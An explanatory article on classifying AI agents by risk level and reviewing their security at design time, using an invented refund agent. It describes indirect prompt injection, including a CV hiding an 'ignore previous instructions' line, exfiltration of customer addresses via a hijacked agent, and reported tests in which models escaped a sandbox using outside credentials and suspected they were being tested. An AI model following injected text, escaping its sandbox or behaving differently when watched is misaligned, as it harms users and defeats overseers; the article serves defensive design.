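# Classifying AI System Controls by Risk Level and Reviewing the Security of AI Agents at the Design Stage

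## Agents, security controls and risk levels

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also find the order, issue the refund and email the customer a confirmation. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run office workflows. Because an agent acts on real systems, the people who build it must decide what it may access or change, what should stop it and how closely someone should inspect it. A common approach is to give the agent a risk level, such as low, medium or high, that determines how much control or scrutiny it needs. Some frameworks call this level a "tier".

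The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on the definition of "agent" and instead lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user.

### The parts of an agent

Consider an invented agent that handles customer refunds, the running example from here on. The agent

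- reads incoming customer email;
- looks up orders and addresses;
- issues refunds of up to $500 without approval;
- can email any address;
- keeps memory within a session;
- makes up to 12 tool calls per case.

A supervisor can halt it.

The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model plans the work and picks each action. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits; here they would include the shop's refund policy. Tools let the agent reach other systems, in this case the order database, the payment system and the mail server. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations.

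How long an agent's memory lasts affects its security. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, distinguish short-term memory, which keeps track of the current task, from a long-term store that the agent can search later. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explained in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that a trick played on an assistant during a conversation usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a false fact in long-term memory can resurface weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. The refund agent forgets everything between sessions, which prevents false facts from carrying over but does not reverse refunds it has already paid.

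IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). The refund agent has only a few tools, but it has a good deal of autonomy in using them because nobody approves its smaller refunds in advance.

### One cycle of reading, deciding and acting

A tool call is a model's request for ordinary software to do something, such as query a database or send an email. The model does not run the operation. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer specifies which tools are available and what inputs each one takes. The model then produces a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. The developer's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do this instead.

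Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The refund agent might handle the case like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. It contains the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the customer's email.
2. The model reads the prompt and requests a lookup of the order.
3. Ordinary code queries the order database and appends the answer to the prompt.
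4. The model reads the longer prompt and requests a $60 refund. Code makes the payment and appends a confirmation.
5. The model requests an email to the customer, and code sends it.
6. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each round because the software resends the earlier text along with the latest tool output. The software converts all of this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, before the model processes it. Items in the prompt have role labels that indicate how much weight the model should give them, with system messages ranking above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. But the model still receives the shop's refund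 policy and a stranger's email as tokens in one sequence.

### Prompt injection

That shared sequence makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as a command. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate had no access to the system and only wrote something it would later read. Anyone who knows the shop's email address could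 try the same trick on the refund agent.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database cannot treat the input as a command. An LLM has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, in which trusted instructions and outside data pass through the same layers of the model with no hard boundary between them.

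Role labels do not appear to supply that boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. They found that injected text occupied the same region of the model's internal representations as the trusted role it imitated. On their account, a command in a web page hijacks an agent because it sounds like the user, even though it is labelled as tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that labels, delimiters and written warnings are good engineering practice but fall short of a hard security boundary.

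A model may ignore an injection in its prompt, so the injection's presence does not mean the attack has succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the two as separate events. A filter that looks for suspicious text targets the injection itself, while a limit on what the agent can do still helps after the model has followed one.

Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection, but not immune. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which off-the-shelf injections succeeded against specially trained agents less than half a percent of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security non-profit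 OWASP was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June.

### Controls, privilege and risk

A control is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security control* more narrowly, as a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. The wider sense suits agents better, since a refund to the wrong person does harm even when no data leaks and every system keeps running. The refund agent already has three controls: the $500 limit, the cap of 12 tool calls and the supervisor's power to halt it. The last may be the weakest, since IMDA warns that agents work so fast that it is hard for overseers to catch an unauthorized action before it causes harm.

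Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the principle to users, programs acting for them and system components generally. One obvious violation is that the refund agent can email any address, when it needs only one to answer a customer.

Giving an agent more access than it needs enlarges its blast radius, which is everything it could affect if it were compromised or made a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to an organization's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The guidance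 sorts agent risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability.

David C suggests estimating the damage from prompt injection by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the refund agent, 12 tool calls at $500 each would allow up to $6,000 in refunds per case, unless another rule limits the number of refunds. The attacker could also have the agent look up customers' addresses and email them to an outside account, and no dollar limit would cap that loss.

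Blast radius describes how much harm could occur, and risk also accounts for how likely that harm is. NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as a function of an event's adverse impact and likelihood, and IMDA uses the same two factors. Neither definition specifies how to combine them. A control can reduce either one. Training a model to resist injections lowers the likelihood of a hijacked refund, and the $500 limit lowers the impact.

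Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, and NIST's *residual risk* entry defines it in nearly the same words. IMDA holds that some risk always remains and that the organization has to judge whether it can accept it. David C applies this to prompt injection, which he doubts anyone will ever fully eliminate. He argues that an LLM may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

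### Rule-enforced and model-based controls

The developer could implement the $500 limit by writing in the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than $500 without approval, or by adding a check to the refund tool that rejects any larger request that lacks an approval. The written instruction is a model-based control, which relies on an AI model's judgment. Trained refusals and injection detectors are also model-based controls. The check in the tool is a rule-enforced control, which ordinary code carries out without relying on the model's judgment.

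The tool-call cycle makes rule-enforced controls possible because every action the model requests passes through ordinary code, which can check the request and block it before it takes effect. Even if an injection succeeds completely against the model, it produces only a request for, say, $5,000, which the check blocks.

For this reason, IMDA advises developers to prefer system-level rules, especially for higher-risk actions. One of its case studies is a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer and lists the employee records the agent may use. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks any that falls outside them, whether the cause is faulty reasoning or an attack.

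However, rules cover only what someone thought to write down and could state precisely. For example, a $400 refund for a lamp that never broke passes the $500 check. IMDA accepts that model-based controls can work best where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, such as with harmful content, which takes too many forms to list. Most agents will need both kinds of control, and the developer has to decide which harms to leave to the model's judgment alone.

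### How small probabilities accumulate

A control that fails rarely can still fail often enough to matter, because agents take many steps and handle many cases. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial, where a trial might be a tool call or an email. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one failure is

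1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each tool call by the refund agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake. In a case that uses all 12 calls, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11.4%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that *p* stays fixed, and real agents often violate both assumptions. When a single flaw causes most failures, they cluster in the same cases, so any given case is less likely to contain a failure than the formula suggests. An early mistake can also cause later ones. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders the wrong amount of stock as a result. This kind of dependence doesn't change the chance of a first error, but it makes the consequences worse.

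Attackers can also change *p* and *n*. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt raises *p* over time, and anyone who can write to a public inbox can strongly influence *n*.

### From design to operation

An agent's life has four stages. During design, a team decides what data the agent will read, which tools and permissions it will have and which controls will surround it. During building, developers write the code and the instructions and connect the tools. During testing, they run the agent on practice cases and simulated attacks. During operation, the agent deals with real customers while logs and monitoring record what it does. The joint guidance of the six agencies instead divides the work into designing, developing, deploying and operating, and places testing within those stages. The order is not strict, since IMDA expects a team that finds an anomaly in a live agent to return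 to its original risk assessment.

Security specialists can examine an agent at more than one of these points. A design-stage review looks at the agent's planned data, tools, permissions and controls before anyone builds it. Later-stage testing is security testing of an agent that already runs, before or after release. A reviewer can see from the refund agent's specification alone that it reads email from strangers and can write to any address. The reviewer needs a working agent to learn how often the model will follow instructions in a malicious email, and by then the shop may have built its refund process around permissions it would rather not remove.

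The shop therefore has two questions to answer about its refund agent: how strictly to control it, and when to examine it.

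## Classifying models, uses, actions or controls

The shop might ask for its refund agent's risk level to decide how strictly to control the agent. The answer depends on what the shop is grading. AI laboratories grade the models they build, the European Union's AI Act mostly grades uses, and a security team may grade each action an agent can take or each control around it. People call all of these "classifying by risk level", but the grades support different decisions.

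| What gets the grade | What the grade measures | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Severe harm the model could cause or help someone cause | Whether a laboratory may train or release it, and to whom |
| Use | Harm to people when a system serves a given purpose | Whether the law allows the use, and with what duties |
| Action or feature | Harm from one kind of operation | Whether the agent may do it alone, with approval or not at all |
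| Control, by necessity | How strongly a rulebook demands it | Whether to install it |
| Control, by consequence of failure | Harm that follows if it stops working | How carefully to build, test and guard it |

### Grading the model

The laboratories' safety frameworks deal with catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Each sets thresholds of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to them.

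OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, while a Critical model also needs them during development. The earlier requirement makes sense if a Critical model could do damage from inside the laboratory.

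OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the test for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about), of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

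On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model then in development. It restricted the model's network and tool access, added monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI can therefore apply stricter controls to a model before anyone has shown that it meets the Critical threshold. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the danger as what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

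A model gets a separate rating for each kind of danger. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's ratings for its two November 2026 models. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves these levels for the threats that need its most rigorous governance, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

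Anthropic originally tied controls to capabilities more closely than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each capability level. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Until October 2024 it also used "ASL" for the models themselves, so "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protections around one.

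In the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, ASLs describe only the safeguards that exist now. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities, so it instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold still names controls, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and special access for trusted users. The looser approach can adapt to safeguards nobody has invented yet, but it is harder to enforce. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what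 counts as good risk assessment, and it does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have at least a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. The same model could meet that description when doing research inside an AI company but not when summarizing someone's notes. Anthropic therefore labels the column "Capability or usage threshold".

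Model grades are also uncertain. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. If an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (a factor of 3 from more hardware and another factor of 3 from better algorithms), a doubled year multiplies it by 9², or 81. Progress is difficult to measure, and it is even harder to determine how much of it is due to AI. In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

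Five days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that this model probably had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a customer who hears that Anthropic has crossed a threshold learns little about the model it is buying.

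Suppose the shop uses the same model in its refund agent and in a note summarizer, which condenses an employee's own notes and has no tools. If someone hijacks the summarizer, the employee gets a misleading summary. If someone hijacks the refund agent, the shop could lose $6,000 in a single case and expose its customers' addresses. Model grading still puts both products at the same level, because the laboratories built it to catch catastrophes, which are far more severe than a few thousand dollars in false refunds.

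AI laboratories apply different safeguards to the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable, which is widely available, blocks penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit writing and most biology research. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which is less restricted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar plan to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers first.

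A capability grade also doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 broke out least often, although it is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. It also suspected more often that it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict. Still, a shop choosing a model for its refund agent would learn more from results like these than from a cybersecurity grade.

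### Grading the use

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and treats other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and the safety parts of certain regulated products. Companies that supply high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks throughout the system's life under Article 9, keep records and make human oversight possible. For some other systems, the Act requires only transparency, so that a chatbot's users, for example, know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses carry few or no obligations under the Act.

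These duties start at different times. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The original text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties and the listed high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company planning around them should check the text now in force.

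The Act is organized around purpose, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models because their purpose isn't known in advance. These rules have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Grading by use separates cases that grading by model would put in the same class. The CV-scoring system that a job candidate tricked with hidden text would probably count as high-risk because it helps decide who gets an interview, but the note summarizer would not. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) makes the same point using the example of an invented fact, which might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document.

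This scheme does little to help the shop protect its money. Customer service is not on the high-risk list, so the refund agent would mainly have to disclose that it is an AI. Yet it can pay out money and send personal data to strangers, while the CV scorer can only return a number. The Act grades them this way because it exists to protect people's safety and rights, and a rejected applicant may lose a livelihood. A use grade also covers the whole agent, so the order lookup and the email tool get the same grade, although only the email tool can send a customer list to an attacker.

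### Grading the action or feature

Security teams can avoid that problem by grading each of the agent's actions. They often begin by separating read actions, which retrieve information without changing the system, from write actions, which change something, for example by paying a refund or deleting a file. They can then ask whether someone could undo the change. An agent might read freely, make reversible changes with some checks, and need a person's approval for irreversible ones.

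For the refund agent, looking up an order is a read action. Issuing a refund is a write action, which the shop can sometimes reverse if the money is still in the recipient's account. Sending an email is also a write action, but nobody can reliably undo it.

Khoo and colleagues recommend grading actions rather than tools. Their framework, called the GovTech framework here because two of its authors work at Singapore's government technology agency, treats running code, making business transactions and sending official communications as separate "capabilities". The word here means what an agent may do with its tools and resources, not the dangerous abilities in the laboratories' policies. Several search tools can perform the same action, so separate rules for each would be repetitive and quickly go out of date. Conversely, a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub can let an agent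 both read proposed changes and commit new code. Grading that connection as one tool would either restrict harmless reading or allow changes to the code without enough checks.

Labels on product features apply the same idea for ordinary users. In 2026 OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for some features, including network access for its coding agent Codex. The label appears where the user decides whether to turn the feature on. It does not restrict the feature, so its value depends on whether people read it and can judge the risk in their own situation.

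Experts appear to want finer control over actions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It ranks permission frameworks for agents' interactions with outside systems third in importance among AI security priorities, and calls for granular permissions that an organization can govern by policy. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that builds agent oversight tools, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. The ranking measures demand for such frameworks but doesn't show that they work.

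Grading actions only by whether they read or write misses some risks. The CV scorer would get a low grade because it only reads, even though its output can keep someone from getting a job. Reading a customer's address would also get a low grade, but it can be the first step in a data leak, which cannot be undone. The grade also depends on where the action happens. Khoo and colleagues consider a hypothetical coding agent that might delete a database. They rate the impact in the middle of their scale because the agent works in a staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it. The same deletion in a live shop would be far worse. An action grade therefore needs to take account of the data and the environment, as well as whether the action reads or writes.

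### Grading the control

A team can grade a control by how necessary it is or by how much harm follows if it fails. The two are easy to confuse because people use "critical" for both. The GovTech framework, for instance, sorts controls into three levels of "criticality", but it defines them by whether a team must adopt the control, should adopt it, or would be well advised to adopt it in a high-risk system.

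An address allow-list is a rule in the mail tool that blocks any recipient not on a list. For the refund agent, the list could contain only the customer's address on file for the current order. The rule takes a few lines of code and would not stand out in a catalogue of recommended practices. A notice telling customers they are dealing with an AI might rank above it, because the law requires one.

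Now suppose the shop relies on the allow-list to let the agent send emails without approval. A support worker, responding to complaints about missing replies, changes the list to accept every address. Nothing visibly breaks, but a stranger can now inject an instruction that makes the agent send customer data anywhere. If the AI notice disappears instead, the shop may break the law, but no data leaks. Classifying the two measures by necessity shows only that the shop needs both. The shop has to consider the consequence of failure to see why it should restrict who can edit the allow-list and test the list after every change.

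The consequence of failure can be put in numbers. Let *W*(*C*) be the worst-case loss with a set of controls *C* in place. For a control *c* in that set, the extra loss if it fails is

*W*(*C* without *c*) − *W*(*C*)

The $500 limit per refund and the cap of 12 tool calls per case keep the refund agent's worst case to $6,000 in refunds. Suppose the payment system would accept refunds of up to $5,000 without the limit, and a case could run to 100 calls without the cap. If only the limit fails, the worst case becomes 12 × $5,000 = $60,000, an increase of $54,000. If only the cap fails, it becomes 100 × $500 = $50,000, an increase of $44,000. If both fail, it becomes 100 × $5,000 = $500,000, an increase of $494,000. This is about five times the sum of the two separate increases, because the worst case is the number of calls multiplied by the largest possible refund.

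Backups distort the grades in a different way. If the shop's mail server enforced the same allow-list as the mail tool, either could fail without any extra loss, so both would get a grade of zero. A manager might conclude that the shop needs neither. Controls that back each other up therefore need a group grade as well as individual grades. The shop should also check that they can't fail together, as they would if both read the same list and someone edited it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this kind of independence in the company's research systems, where network controls are designed so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet.

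The other schemes don't account well for the allow-list. The model and use grades don't reflect it, and the action grade may reflect it misleadingly. Once the list is in place, sending email looks low-risk, and a later reviewer may see the low grade without seeing that it depends on the list. A safer record would give the action's grade before and after controls and name the control that accounts for the difference.

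### Combining the grades

OpenAI already combines several of these grades. Since August 2026 it has required its strictest security for work involving Astra or its cybersecurity models, and for cyber-related work with any other model. Its monitoring rules also depend on tool use. OpenAI requires monitoring for models at or above the level of Sol, a less capable sibling of Astra, whenever reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluation involves tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring for any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which is a good reason to decide where monitoring is needed most. It also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate.

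The shop can do something similar on a smaller scale. It should start with the use, because a banned purpose ends the discussion and a high-risk one brings legal duties. It should then grade each action in light of that use and the data involved, choose controls for the dangerous actions, and grade those controls by what happens if they fail. The model's grade matters most when an agent has broad tools, such as the ability to run code. A model that can find unknown security flaws has little room to use that skill if all it can do is look up orders, pay refunds and send emails. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

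| Object | Assessment | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The task needs none of its dangerous abilities | Uses the restricted public version |
| Use | Customer service, outside the AI Act's high-risk list | Tells customers they are dealing with an AI |
| Looking up an order | Read action, exposes personal data | Allows it only for the order in the current case |
| Issuing a refund | Write action, sometimes recoverable | Allows up to $500, and requires approval above that |
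| Sending an email | Write action, irreversible | Allows it only to the address on file for the order |
| Refund limit and allow-list | Serious loss if either fails | Restricts who can edit them and retests after every change |

The lookup restriction matters because the attacker might also be a customer. The allow-list would then let the agent email the attacker, and without a limit on lookups, that email could contain other customers' data.

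A company with dozens of agents doesn't need to repeat most of the work in the four kinds of grading for each agent. The laboratory grades the model, a lawyer can check a group of similar uses against the Act's list, and agents that share a mail tool can share the assessment of its actions. This matters because Khoo and colleagues consider even a single in-depth, customized assessment of every agent unsustainable in the long run. The company still has to work out which controls each agent's low grades depend on. For the refund agent, that means looking at three tools and a handful of rules.

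## How a system's risk level is calculated

So far the shop has described its refund agent in words, such as "write action, irreversible". To turn these descriptions into a risk level, someone has to decide which facts about the agent count and how to combine them. The published methods consider similar facts but combine them differently, so the same agent can be rated medium risk under one method and high risk under another.

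### Factors that affect impact and likelihood

IMDA lists factors that raise or lower an agent's risk and sorts them by whether they affect impact or likelihood. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Factor | Affects | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in this use | Impact | Fairly low, because the agent pays out money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees orders and addresses, but keeps nothing between sessions |
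| Access to external systems | Impact | Can send data to any email address |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can write as well as read, but has only a few tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | The shop can recover some refunds, but cannot recall emails |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses its own steps, with no approval up to $500 |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Must judge whether a complaint deserves a refund |
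| Access to external systems | Likelihood | Reads email from strangers |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Lower if the shop runs the agent itself |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through one case at a time |

Access to external systems appears twice because it can raise both the likelihood of an attack and its impact. For example, attackers can reach an agent through incoming email and use its outgoing email to send out stolen data.

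IMDA attaches no scores or weights to these factors, so two teams could agree on every row of the table and still choose different risk levels. In one of IMDA's case studies, however, the office automation company Dayos scored every type of IT support ticket before replacing its ticket system with an agent. It scored them on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, fell into the lowest risk level. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, fell into the middle level, and the remaining 10%, such as security changes, fell into the highest.

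The third question is unusual and useful, since a plan to have a person check everything helps little if nobody has the time. The answer to the first question depends on who might be making the request. A password reset is harmless if the agent misreads an employee's request, but it could give an impostor access to the account. The case study doesn't explain how Dayos combined the three answers.

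### The TrustX framework

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) of the Responsible AI Institute give an explicit rule in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework*. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and picks one of five autonomy levels, and the rule turns these into a low, medium or high risk level. The dimensions are in four sets of three, covering decisions, actions, persistence and control, and data. The last column below shows the scores for the original refund agent, before the shop adds any restrictions.

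| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Acts alone, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function or domain | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps, with possible knock-on errors | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 |
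| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems or several domains | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise, or public-facing | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
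| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partially reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the organization's most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions or by inference | 1 |
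| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3 |

The agent scores 3 for action authority because it pays refunds, and 3 for data egress (the ways data can leave) because it can email any address. It scores 1 for blast radius because the cap of 12 tool calls keeps the harm from any single case small. It scores 2 for reversibility because the shop can recover some of the money.

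The five autonomy levels come from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the role left to the user:

- L1, operator: the user directs every action.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a risky situation or needs approval.
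- L5, observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

Liu and colleagues treat L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. The refund agent is at L4 because it needs a person's approval only for refunds above $500.

The assessor then adds up the scores and divides by the number of dimensions that apply to the agent. The final rule uses this average, the highest single score and the autonomy level:

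- **High** if any dimension scores 3, or if the agent is at L5.
- **Medium** if the highest score is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5. L3 or L4 also raises an agent to medium if it is on the borderline between low and medium.
- **Low** if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The refund agent's 12 scores add up to 22, for an average of about 1.83. The agent is high risk because it has two 3s, either of which would have been enough.

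### Lowering the refund agent's level

The shop can lower the risk level by restricting the agent. Suppose the agent can only prepare refunds, which something outside the model must release, and can email only the customer's address on file. The scores for action authority and data egress both fall from 3 to 2. This lowers the total to 20 and the average to about 1.67, which makes the agent medium risk. The shop has to make both changes, because if it made only one, the other score would stay at 3 and keep the agent at high risk.

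The new level depends on what "regulated" means. The agent reads customers' names and addresses, which data protection law covers in the European Union and many other places. If that makes them regulated data, data sensitivity rises to 3 and the agent is high risk again. Liu and colleagues appear to use the word more narrowly. They score a sample shopping and payments agent at 2 for data sensitivity although it keeps customers' account histories, and their checklist of additional risk factors lists personal information and regulated data separately. But they don't define "regulated", so a cautious compliance officer could reasonably choose the stricter reading.

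Assessors who agree on exactly what the agent does could also interpret other phrases in the rubric differently. The agent answers email from the public, so one assessor could call it "public-facing" and raise its blast radius from 1 to 3. Nobody can recall a sent email, so another could score reversibility at 3. A third could argue that the original $500 limit already made the agent's authority less than "full", which would lower its score.

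### What the average contributes

Liu and colleagues include the average score in their rule to separate low risk from medium, but it never affects the result under their stated thresholds. An agent is high risk if any score is 3 and medium risk if its highest score is 2, whatever the average. The remaining agents score 1 on everything, so their average is 1, which is below the 1.5 threshold.

The borderline clause for L3 and L4 has little effect, because an agent with all 1s is not near the threshold. An agent at either level should also score at least 2 for autonomy, since nobody approves every action it takes. In practice, the risk level is therefore the highest of the twelve scores, except that L5 can also make it high.

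This makes a low risk rating hard to get. An agent must have no memory, handle only public or non-sensitive data, and score 1 on the ten other dimensions. Liu and colleagues work through seven sample profiles, one for each type of agent in their scheme. Four are rated high, three medium and none low. One of the medium profiles is for a tool that suggests code while a programmer types and can't change anything unless the programmer accepts the suggestion. It scores 1 on ten dimensions, but 2 on persistence and data sensitivity because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues list this kind of tool as one they expect to be low risk.

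The scoring of the sample transaction agent has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues describe the agent as a system for executing purchases, payments and claims, yet give it a 1 for action authority, a score their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A 3 would fit the description better and would make the agent high risk instead of medium. They add that medium is arguably the lowest defensible level for any customer-facing transaction agent. They also call the scores illustrative, so the error does not invalidate the method, but it shows that a plausible total of 15 can hide a wrong score in the most important dimension.

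Liu and colleagues advise readers to score the specific system instead of inferring its risk level from the type of agent. The refund agent, for example, could be classed as a transaction agent, which is rated medium risk in the samples, or as a tool-using agent, which is rated high. It also resembles the customer service agents they mention under "autonomous agents", another high-risk type.

### The case for letting one score decide

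Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too restrictive, because a single score of 3 puts an agent at the highest risk level and the extra governance could discourage useful products. They cite the software that Britain's National Health Service uses to listen to consultations and write notes. It has high-risk features but has made clinics more efficient.

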